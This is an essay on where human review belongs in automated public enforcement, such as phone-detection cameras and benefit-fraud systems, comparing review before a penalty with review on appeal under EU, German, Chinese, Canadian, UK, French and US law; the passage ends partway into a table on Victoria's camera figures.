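# Human review in automated public enforcement: where it should sit, and whether leaving it to appeal is enough

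## What is automated public enforcement, and what is human review in it for?

Automated public enforcement is a public authority's use of software to detect suspected breaches of the law and to impose or prepare penalties or the loss of benefits. Examples include speed cameras that lead to fines and programs that search unemployment claims for signs of fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes two more from American federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. The study counts detecting, investigating and prosecuting as enforcement, but for the person affected, enforcement lasts until the authority has collected the money or stopped the benefit.

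In many of these systems, an official can check the software's work, either before the penalty takes effect or only afterwards, if the affected person appeals. Waiting for appeals saves a good deal of staff time, since officials handle only the cases that people bring. Whether reviewing only on appeal still serves the purpose of human review depends on what that purpose is and on what a reviewer can see at each point.

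### One driver, stage by stage

A young woman on a provisional licence might be driving her father's car in New South Wales when her phone rings. As she hands it to the friend beside her, a camera above the road photographs the car. The state has enforced its phone rules this way since 2020. Transport for NSW's *Inquiry into Road Transport Amendment (Mobile Phone Detection) Bill 2019* (2019), a submission to the state parliament, describes the process the government planned.

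In the first stage, long before she gets into the car, officials and engineers turn the rule into software. Fully licensed drivers may make calls and play music if the phone sits in a cradle or can be used without touching it. Provisional drivers may not use a phone at all while driving, except to pass it to a passenger. Software can be trained to find a phone-shaped object in a driver's hand, but passing the phone to a passenger is harder to recognise by shape, so that exception may well be left out at this stage. The officials and engineers never see an individual driver, but a change they make alters the result for every driver.

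The next stage is detection. One image identifies the vehicle, another, taken from a shallow angle, is meant to show a phone held to the ear, and a third, taken from a steep angle, is meant to show texting below shoulder height. Software then marks the images that probably show an offence and deletes the rest, usually within an hour, without anyone having looked at them. A human reviewer can therefore clear a driver whom the software wrongly marked, but cannot find one whom it missed. The system is designed this way because of the number of vehicles it checks. In the 2019 pilot, the cameras checked over 8.5 million vehicles and detected about 100,000 drivers using phones illegally, roughly 1.2%. The state has since expanded the programme to 135 million checks a year, according to *Mobile phone detection cameras*, a page by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA.

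A flag is a case that the system marks as a suspected breach. A flag is wrong if the person committed no breach or their case falls under an exception. The flag on the driver in this example is wrong because her case falls under an exception. Four people may now look at her case.

| Who looks | What they see | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer at the camera company | A cropped, enlarged picture of the driver, with no number plate, time, place or passenger | Confirm a likely offence or drop the case |
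| An officer of Revenue NSW, the state's fines office, before the notice | The evidence, plus an image that identifies the vehicle, with passengers pixelated | Issue a penalty notice or decline to |
| Revenue NSW again, on request | The same evidence and the driver's account of the error | Let the notice stand or withdraw it |
| A magistrate, if the driver chooses court | The photograph and the driver's own evidence | Decide whether the case holds up |

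The company's reviewer sees a hand and a phone and confirms the offence. The state roads agency verifies the file and passes it on. The Revenue NSW officer sees a blur where the friend was sitting and also confirms the offence. None of them has been careless. The cropping and blurring that protect people's privacy also remove the best visible sign that the exception applied.

After the decision, a notice goes to her father as the registered operator. The law treats him as the responsible person unless he names the driver within 21 days. At 2019 rates, the penalty was $344 and five demerit points. He can view a cropped copy of the picture online for free. Once he has named her, she can ask Revenue NSW to review the notice, also for free. This internal review is the first time anyone in the process hears about the friend. If Revenue NSW upholds the notice, she can take the matter to court.

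If she had been holding a wallet, she would also have had to prove that it wasn't a phone. The bill proposed that a court should presume the object in the photograph was a phone unless the driver showed, on the balance of probabilities, that it was something else. Transport for NSW defended this by saying that the driver is the one who knows what the object was, and that the prosecution must still prove the rest of the offence.

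The last stage is collection. Staff there can typically decide how and when a person pays, but have little say over whether she should. If an appeal has suspensive effect, the authority does not enforce the penalty while the appeal is pending. Otherwise, she may have to pay before the appeal is decided.

In New South Wales, the checks by the company and by Revenue NSW before the notice are early review, meaning that a person looks at the case before an adverse decision takes effect. An adverse decision is one that makes someone lose money, a benefit, a licence or a legal status. The free second look and the court hearing are review on appeal, which happens only after the decision and only if the affected person asks for it. South Australia also has early review. According to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a human adjudicator verifies each detection there and a trained police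 officer validates it again before a notice goes out.

Two early checks may give less protection than they seem to, because each is useful only if the reviewer would sometimes disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes disagreement less likely. Reviewers who spend their whole working day looking at pictures that software has already marked as offences are likely to be prone to it.

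### The same stages in benefits, tax and immigration

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated nearly the whole sequence. Its system, MIDAS, flagged claimants for fraud and sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor. It charged those who failed to answer and began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law places people in automated decisions, report that all this happened without any human involvement. The stages were the same as in the driver's case, but Michigan had left out the two early checks, and the notice often failed to reach the person who needed to object.

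In tax enforcement, the decision stage can be absent in law as well as in practice. Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* discusses Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, an Australian case about a computer-generated letter. Most of the judges held that there had been no "decision", because producing the letter had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". On that reasoning, a person could receive an official letter about her tax but have no decision to appeal.

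Immigration decisions follow a similar sequence, but the stakes are higher. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, lists students in the UK who lost their visas among its examples of unfair and unlawful automated decisions, alongside migrants in London and disabled people in Manchester whose benefits stopped on the basis of algorithmic outputs. A wrongly fined driver can get her $344 refunded, but a student who has had to leave the country in the middle of a degree can't recover the lost year.

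These systems also differ in how they produce a flag. A speed camera applies a fixed rule written by programmers, so anyone who knows the rule and the reading can work out the result. The phone camera uses machine learning, in which software derives its own way of classifying images from training examples. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, distinguishes systems that programmers control from those so complex that nobody can predict their output, "however well informed".

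The difference between fixed rules and learned classifiers affects what a reviewer can do. A fixed-rule system usually goes wrong because of bad data or a badly written condition, and everyone in the same position then gets the same wrong result. An official can redo the calculation by hand and may notice the pattern. A learned classifier may misread one photograph but not the next, for reasons nobody wrote down, so the reviewer can only judge the evidence independently and compare that judgment with the classifier's.

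Fixed rules can still require judgement, though. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Lisa Shay and others which showed that even a speed limit can be indeterminate when programmers try to encode it. If a car drifts over the limit four times in one journey, somebody has to decide whether that counts as one offence or four.

### What a reviewer might be for

Policymakers who put a person into such a system rarely say what that person is meant to do. Crootof and colleagues want them to first answer the question "What do we want humans in a loop to do?", since without an answer nobody can tell whether adding the person helped. They identify nine roles. The person may correct outputs, take over or stop the system when it fails, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, bear liability, show that somebody did something, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would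 otherwise remove, or link the system to its users.

Some of these roles do nothing for the driver. A reviewer who is there only to show that a safeguard exists need never change a result, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight also does harm, because it lends legitimacy to faulty systems without fixing them. The roles that matter to an affected person serve four purposes.

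The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors. A later audit of MIDAS found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added, and 44% is still an alarming error rate after human review. Correcting errors includes correcting bias, since a system may be right on average and still put most of its wrong flags on one group.

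Human review also allows for discretion when the software has worked as designed. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction. In their medical example, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. The equivalent in enforcement is a driver who broke a rule for a reason its drafters never considered. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. But they add that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. The power to depart from that output also has little effect if nobody uses it. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) argues that officials who in practice always defer to a system may be acting unlawfully, even if they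 keep the authority to override it.

The third purpose is to hear the person and give reasons. A driver can answer the case against her only if she knows what it is, and reasons help her decide whether to accept the result or challenge it. Hearing people and giving reasons also shows them respect, whatever the outcome, and affects whether they accept decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI involvement in a decision rose, although the origin of the data mattered far more to people than who or what had decided. They also warn that a reviewer who does not understand the output can offer only a rationalisation after the fact. Generative AI makes such text very easy to produce, and AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines what happens to reason-giving when no responsible official has done the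 reasoning.

Finally, review can make someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues sensibly hold that a person may fairly carry responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, she is what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human part of a system that absorbs the blame and so protects the people who designed or bought it. It would be unfair to blame the camera company's reviewer for the young woman's fine, because the reviewer had only one cropped photograph and a set of business rules to work from.

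One reviewer can serve several of these purposes, but an arrangement that suits one may be useless for another. The company's reviewer can correct errors that show in a picture, but he cannot hear the driver's account because he does not know who she is. Crootof and colleagues call the habit of ignoring such limits the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators notice something that an algorithm does badly, add a person who is supposed to do it well, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. Often the person instead gets a new and harder job, such as staying alert through thousands of cases in which nothing is wrong.

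### Do people have a right to a human decision?

If each purpose could be met in some other way, there would be no need to insist on a person. Aziz Huq comes close to saying this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that people are involved in every machine decision because they choose the type of model, select and label the training data, and maintain the system. Every system would therefore already satisfy a right to "some human involvement", so the demand has to be that a person exercise judgement after the software has classified the particular individual. Huq calls this "ex post" review. His term covers both early review and review on appeal, and some of his objections apply to only one of them.

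His main objection is that human review may add errors. He cites two studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. He also cites American federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, after judges gained more freedom to depart from guidelines in 2005. These findings concern forecasting and punishment. They may not carry over to reviewing a phone photograph, because checking a claim about the past against a picture is a simpler task.

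Huq then addresses the case that most people find persuasive. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that wealth, education and confidence are more likely to predict who appeals than having a valid complaint, and that reviewers cannot easily tell honest appellants from the rest. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents who successfully contest low grades that their children deserved.

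In an invented example, an authority issues 1,000 fines, of which 50 are wrong. Ten of those 50 people appeal, and so do 100 of the 950 who deserved their fines. A reviewer who judges nine cases in ten correctly cancels nine wrong fines and ten right ones, so total errors rise from 50 to 51. If the same reviewer instead checks all 1,000 flags before any notice goes out, five wrong fines survive and 95 guilty drivers escape, which makes 100 errors. Early review therefore produces the most errors of the three options, but it leaves only five innocent people with fines, against 41 under the appeal system and 50 with no review. Huq's conclusion depends heavily on how the two kinds of error compare. He is right that letting off the guilty does harm, and his example of a released defendant who goes on to commit a serious violent crime is a grave one, but an uncollected traffic fine is not a grave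 harm.

Huq also argues that where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a person's other reasons cannot change the result, so hearing them would achieve little. And if the software keeps missing a relevant fact, he thinks it is better to change the software, since correcting individual cases leaves the fault in place for everyone who does not complain. Instead of a human decision, he would give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality. The young woman's case fits his argument fairly well. Redesigning the picture so that a reviewer can see a second hand reaching for the phone would help every driver in her position, including those who would have paid without complaint, but passengers would lose some privacy.

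*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes the opposing principle of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about others who resemble them. Binns traces it to Aristotle's remark that human behaviour is among the things on which one cannot "pronounce rightly in general terms". A machine-learning model cannot meet that standard because it gives the same output for everyone with the same list of features. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but the model still judges each person as a member of a group. A person in the loop can consider information that the model never received and mitigating circumstances that it could not take into account. Binns writes only that the human "may be able to" serve individual justice, and he acknowledges that this is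 impractical for anyone who hopes to automate the decision.

Huq responds to this objection by conceding that statistical evidence, though fine for prediction, is a different matter when the state assigns responsibility for something that has already happened. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner can bet that it is blue now, while a friend who walks past can see whether it is. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual color. Huq thinks the concession does little harm to his argument because most official uses of machine learning are predictions, but it matters a great deal for enforcement, which is largely about the past. A phone camera mostly avoids the problem, since the photograph depends on what the driver did. A penalty for fraud that rested only on a claimant's resemblance to earlier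 fraudsters would be like the owner's bet, because it would not depend on whether the claimant had committed fraud.

Binns and Huq still differ over what counts as a mistake. Both would call the young woman's fine wrong, because the rule contains the exception. Suppose instead that she had picked up the phone to call an ambulance for her friend, and that the rule made no allowance for it. A perfectly calibrated system would fine her. On Binns's principle, that result may be unjust, and only someone free to look beyond the listed facts could correct it. Huq can reply that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. He also holds that machines should not make decisions that call for morally charged judgement, so the remaining dispute is whether routine penalties ever call for it. It is hard to believe that they never do, though such cases may be rare enough that a person need not look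 at every flag to find them.

Whether review defeats its purpose by waiting for an appeal therefore depends on what that purpose is, and the same late review may serve one purpose and fail another. For the young woman, the free review at Revenue NSW is the first time anyone listens to her, and no check before the notice could have given her that without first finding out who she was. Another driver gets an equally wrong notice, cannot face the paperwork, and pays, so the error goes uncorrected even though the same review was open to him.

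## When does the law require a person to step in?

When a driver pays a wrong fine without objecting, the law often doesn't require anyone to have looked at his case. Many legal systems guarantee only that an official will review it if he asks. Others require a person to be involved before the decision, but usually with exceptions that an authority can use to automate its penalties. The main rules, as of late 2026, differ in when they require a person and which decisions they cover.

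| Rule | When a person must act | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision | A law can authorise full automation |
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Before the decision, if it involves discretion | Fines, benefits and taxes come under other statutes |
| China: Administrative Penalty Law, Article 41 | Before a camera record becomes evidence | The duty falls on the authority, with no mention of a human |
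| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Before the decision, if the stakes are high | Federal bodies only |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Not yet in application; probably excludes traffic cameras |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | After the decision, on request | The person has to ask |
| France: data protection law as amended in 2018 | On an administrative appeal | The person has to appeal |
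| US: constitutional due process | Before or after, depending on a balancing test | Guarantees a chance to be heard, which people can miss |

### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A fine or a stopped benefit easily qualifies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has treated this right as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows' note on the ruling. It therefore also protects people who never complain.

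Another law firm, TLT, lists three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if a contract makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. Public enforcement relies on the third. A parliament can authorise automatic fines as long as the law also contains suitable safeguards, which the CJEU has read as including at least a right to obtain human intervention, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. So although Article 22 by default requires a person to be involved before the decision, an authority authorised by such a law need only provide one afterwards, to those who ask. A separate directive, with a similar ban and exception, covers police who process data to prosecute criminal offences, which in some countries include traffic offences.

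An authority without such a statute may still say that its officials make the decisions and the software only advises. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, makes that harder to argue. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA replied that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

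The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first rests on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second is that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because people subject to automated decisions have a right to information about the logic involved. The bank would have to explain logic it didn't know, while the company that calculated the score would have no duty to explain it.

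Both arguments apply well to a benefits office that buys a fraud score and stops payments whenever the score is high, but less well to a phone camera. An officer who looks at the photograph can examine the evidence and form her own view, whereas a bank clerk has only the score.

"Almost all cases" is also an awkward measure of reliance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 flags are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything has an override rate of zero, while one who cancels 15 of the wrong flags and nothing else has an override rate of 1.5%. Both follow the software in almost all cases, but the second has a catch rate of 75% and has plainly exercised judgement. A court that had only the override rate could mistake a good system with a careful reviewer for one that nobody checks.

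Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording its general ban as a list of permitted cases, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper by the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the ban. But the list kept the same three exceptions, so public authorities would still have needed a law. The change may not survive, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop it. The member states settled their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that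 the European Parliament still had no position, which it needed before negotiations between the institutions could begin. The original Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

### Discretion, evidence and stakes

Germany has a narrower rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Software may therefore withdraw a permit if a statute requires withdrawal once a fee is ninety days late and a legal provision allows that decision to be automated. If the statute leaves withdrawal to the authority's discretion, an official has to decide.

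This is close to the distinction that Huq and Binns argued over, between applying listed facts and judging a person's circumstances. The line is sensible, but much everyday enforcement falls outside it. Speeding fines come under the Administrative Offences Act, and most benefit decisions come under the Social Code. Section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and German tax law has a similar rule. Both rules depend on a person or a program identifying the cases where such a reason exists.

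In Germany, an authority that automates its decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act or the Social Code must consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic process would have missed. A claimant's remark in a free-text box can therefore require the authority to look beyond the standard fields, but the duty does not help people who never get the chance to report such facts.

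Chinese law is more specific about cameras. Under Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, an authority must have its monitoring equipment pass a legal and technical review, mark it clearly and publish its location. The authority must check that each record is true, clear, complete and accurate, and it may not base a penalty on a record that it has not checked or that fails the check. Because the authority must do this before using the record as evidence, a driver benefits without having to ask. But Article 41 places the duty on "administrative organs" and does not explicitly require a human to perform it. An authority might try to satisfy it with a second program, which could confirm that an image is sharp but might be no better than the first at recognising an exception.

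Authorities must also inform the driver promptly and must not restrict the right to answer the accusation. In a 2005 Beijing case, a vegetable seller named Du Baoliang found out that he had committed 105 violations at the same spot over about ten months, for which he owed 10,500 yuan. Prompt notice would have let him change his route or dispute the sign after the first violation.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires an impact assessment that places each system at one of four levels according to the seriousness of its effects. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, but software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two, where effects are reversible and fairly brief. The directive does not cover provincial and city authorities, which run most traffic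 enforcement.

The German and Canadian tests can give opposite answers. Germany's general rule would require a person to be involved in deciding whether to withdraw a cheap permit, because the decision involves discretion, even though it does little harm. The rule would not require a person for a calculation that ends a disabled person's income, which may involve no discretion. Canada's rule would require a person only in the income case, because the harm is great. Neither test is enough on its own, since someone can lose their home through an arithmetic mistake.

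### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rule on human oversight, Article 14, but it mostly concerns how companies design systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider, usually the system's developer, must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which in enforcement is the public authority, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The provider must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first mention of a cognitive bias in EU legislation.

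They doubt that the duty will achieve much. Automation bias stems from the reviewer's motivation and the organisation around her as well as the system's design, and the provider controls only the design. The duty is also difficult to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a reviewer's decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and often nobody does.

Article 14 also does not require anyone to check each output. Those who oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. An authority could arguably comply by having a few supervisors watch error rates and intervene when something looks wrong. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for law enforcement.

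Even Article 14 probably does not cover traffic cameras, because it applies only to high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place AI that checks for speeding, running red lights or using a phone while driving outside that list's law enforcement and biometrics categories. They treat number plate readers the same way, because these identify vehicles, not people. The guidelines are a draft and, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, would not be binding even in final form, since only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation.

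The Annex III list also includes safety components in the management of road traffic, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A motorist's argument that a phone camera qualifies because it exists to prevent crashes would look weak, because a camera that produces a fine days later does not help to operate the road as a signal controller does.

Benefit systems are more likely to qualify, because the list covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Recital 59 of the Act, however, excludes administrative proceedings by tax authorities from the law enforcement category. Software that only executes rules written by people is not an "AI system" under the Act, so Article 14 does not apply to a fixed-rule debt program, even one that takes money from thousands of people.

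No authority has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted one part of the Digital Omnibus that July, and the National Law Review reports that the date is now 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped those standards would bring research on automation bias into the Act.

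The regulation also weakens a duty that does apply to traffic cameras. Article 4 of the AI Act required everyone who provides or deploys AI, whether high-risk or not, to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The original duty was one of the few parts of the Act that addressed the work of an officer who approves phone-camera images all day.

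### Automation first, a person afterwards

The UK has moved openly towards human review after the decision. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This changes less for public authorities, because the old rule already allowed automation that the law had authorised. But an authority now has to provide safeguards after automated decisions, rather than find an exception before it can automate.

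Under the Act, the police and other law enforcement bodies may sometimes withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This late review happens even if nobody appeals, which avoids the objection that only confident or well-resourced people benefit. There is no obvious reason to confine this requirement to cases where the authority has kept something secret.

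France made a similar choice in 2018, with firmer conditions. Its parliament allowed the administration to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Members of parliament challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, and the Council upheld it that June because of its safeguards. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, the administration must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data. The person must also be able to bring an administrative appeal, which the administration may not decide solely by algorithm.

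The Council also barred the administration from basing a decision solely on a machine-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. An authority must be able to explain in detail how it applied the system to the person, so it may not rely solely on a system it cannot explain.

Under the French rule, a person who appeals cannot simply receive the same automatic result again. People who do not appeal may never have a person look at their case. The rule covers only administrative appeals, so it does not apply to French speeding fines, which fall under criminal procedure.

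### How long can a hearing wait in the United States?

American courts decide this under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to hold a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. The city already had staff review each case before payments stopped. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and the recipient could ask a higher official in writing to review the case. The Court found this insufficient because recipients could not speak to the decision-maker in person or question the witnesses against them, and many could not put their case well in writing. It also gave weight to the fact that someone wrongly cut off loses the means to live while waiting for the decision to be corrected.

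Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* set the test that courts still use. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing, although he could have one later. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

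The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the question was mainly medical, and doctors' written reports were a fairly reliable way to answer it.

The logic resembles a cost-benefit calculation, though the Court did not write it as one. An extra check is worth having if (p₀ − p₁) × H > C, where p₀ is the share of decisions that are wrong without the check, p₁ the share wrong with it, H the harm from a wrong decision, and C the cost of checking one case. Suppose 5% of flags are wrong and a $10 check would reduce this to 1%. The check is worth having if a wrong decision does more than $250 of harm. A claimant who can't pay her rent for six months suffers far more than that, but a driver who pays a $344 fine and gets it back on appeal probably doesn't.

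But that assumes the driver appeals. If four in five wrongly fined drivers never do, the average unrefunded loss is about $275, and the early check is worth its cost, leaving aside any guilty drivers it releases by mistake. The Court mostly considered what a claimant loses while waiting for a hearing, which is the right measure only for people who ask for one.

The statistics in the case had the same weakness, because they did not count errors that nobody appealed. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took to the later appeal stage, but only 3.3% of decisions overall. Eldridge preferred the higher figure and the government the lower one, but the Court thought neither settled whether the procedure was fair.

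Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made a different objection in 1976. He argued that courts using the test value procedure almost entirely for its accuracy and neglect dignity and equality. On this view, the test helps correct errors but gives too little weight to people's wish to be heard.

*Dixon v. Love* (1977) is the closest of these cases to automated enforcement. Illinois withdrew drivers' licences based on their traffic convictions, under rules that made the result largely automatic, and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this because a licence mattered less than subsistence benefits, the state had an interest in removing dangerous drivers quickly, and the scheme made some allowance for hardship, including for people who drove for a living. Above all, the risk of error was low, since Love did not dispute his convictions and had been able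 to defend himself in court against each one.

*Dixon* gives limited support to an authority that wants to automate first and review later. Illinois automated the counting of offences that courts had already established, whereas a phone camera automates the finding that an offence took place. Before Eldridge's payments stopped in *Mathews*, doctors and officials had assessed him and he had been able to reply in writing. The Court allowed an oral hearing to wait in both cases, but it did not consider a system in which no person had judged anything. Michigan's MIDAS was much closer to such a system, and in 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a due process case against officials involved with it.

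Most American camera fines raise a less severe problem, because the vehicle's owner can usually ask for a hearing before having to pay. Due process guarantees that opportunity and proper notice of it. If the owner misses the deadline, the fine can become final without a hearing, and this usually doesn't violate the Constitution.

### When is a click a decision?

Where the law requires human involvement before a decision, authorities can be tempted to assign someone who does very little. EU data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018. Under these, an organisation cannot avoid the ban by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. The new UK law has a similar test of "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider how far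 the decision relied on profiling.

The Revenue NSW officer from the earlier example would have trouble meeting this standard if it applied in Australia. She has the authority to refuse a notice, but she would struggle to consider all the relevant data when the passenger has been blurred in the image.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, goes further in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful if it improves decisions, and says oversight during operation may matter most because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. It advises organisations to presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS presents this as practical guidance, not as legal interpretation, so a fined driver could not rely on it in court.

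In two Florida cases, judges examined the click by which an officer approves a red-light camera case. Florida lets cities use these cameras, but a trained officer must issue the citation. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), the city had hired a private company to run its cameras. The company's staff reviewed the images, discarded those they thought showed no violation and sent the rest to an officer. If the officer clicked to accept a case, the company's system produced and posted a notice. If the owner did not pay, the system then produced and posted a citation with the officer's electronic signature. A state appeals court held that the city had unlawfully handed its power to the company. The company chose which cases the officer would see and did nearly everything after the click, and the court thought the officer merely went along with the company's decision.

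Four years later, the Florida Supreme Court disagreed. *Jimenez v. State* (2018) concerned the city of Aventura, which used the same company and a similar process. The court held that state law allowed a contractor to sort images under written guidelines, as long as an officer decided whether there was probable cause and whether to issue the citation. Aventura's guidelines told the company to forward doubtful images to the police, which left it little discretion. The court treated printing and mailing the citation afterwards as clerical work.

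*Jimenez* is right about the company's sorting, because discarding an image spares a driver a fine and gives no driver grounds to complain. An innocent driver's protection depends on what the officer does with the remaining images. On that point, the court was satisfied that the officer had the power to decide and that the city's procedure required her to use it. The court did not make the validity of the citation depend on how often she disagreed with the company, how long she looked at each image or whether she would have caught a mistake.

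In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the CJEU looked past the formal division of roles and asked how closely the bank's decisions followed the score. Under *Jimenez*, an officer who had approved all of the last 10,000 images could still point to the procedure. A European court applying *SCHUFA* would have reason to treat her record as evidence that the software had made the decisions, but it would first need to know how many of the images showed no violation.

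## Do reviewers who check before a penalty is issued catch the machine's mistakes?

Queensland's auditors have published figures showing how often reviewers reject what the software flags. Reviewers there check phone-camera images much as they do in New South Wales. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2024 the software for the state's phone and seatbelt cameras made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. Those reviewers rejected about 95% of them and forwarded 137,000 to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officials looked at each case. The officials rejected about 17% of those, and the state issued 114,000 fines.

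About 24 in 25 of the software's flags in Queensland ended without a fine. If these reviewers had simply approved every flag, the state would have issued something like 2.7 million fines.

That doesn't mean the software was failing, because whoever sets up an image classifier has to choose how sure it must be before it flags an image. A low threshold sends reviewers many images of innocent drivers but misses few guilty ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. Queensland's auditors treat the large number of company reviews as a safeguard, because it lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. A flag means little more than that an image is worth checking, and the software still removed 98.7% of the work.

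The override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers reject, therefore depends on how high that bar is set as well as on how careful the reviewers are. If the company raised the bar, the rate would fall even if the reviewers were just as careful.

The company's staff and the officials also see very different mixes of cases. A company reviewer rejects nineteen images in twenty, so approving one is the exception and needs a reason. The official who sees the case next approves five in six, so if anyone in this chain starts approving cases out of habit, it is probably the official.

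### Victoria's double check

Victoria's cameras detect the same offences from trailers that a contractor, Jenoptik, moves between sites. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), covers July 2023 to September 2025. The cameras photographed about 31.4 million vehicles in that period, and the police issued 188,493 fines.

| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles |
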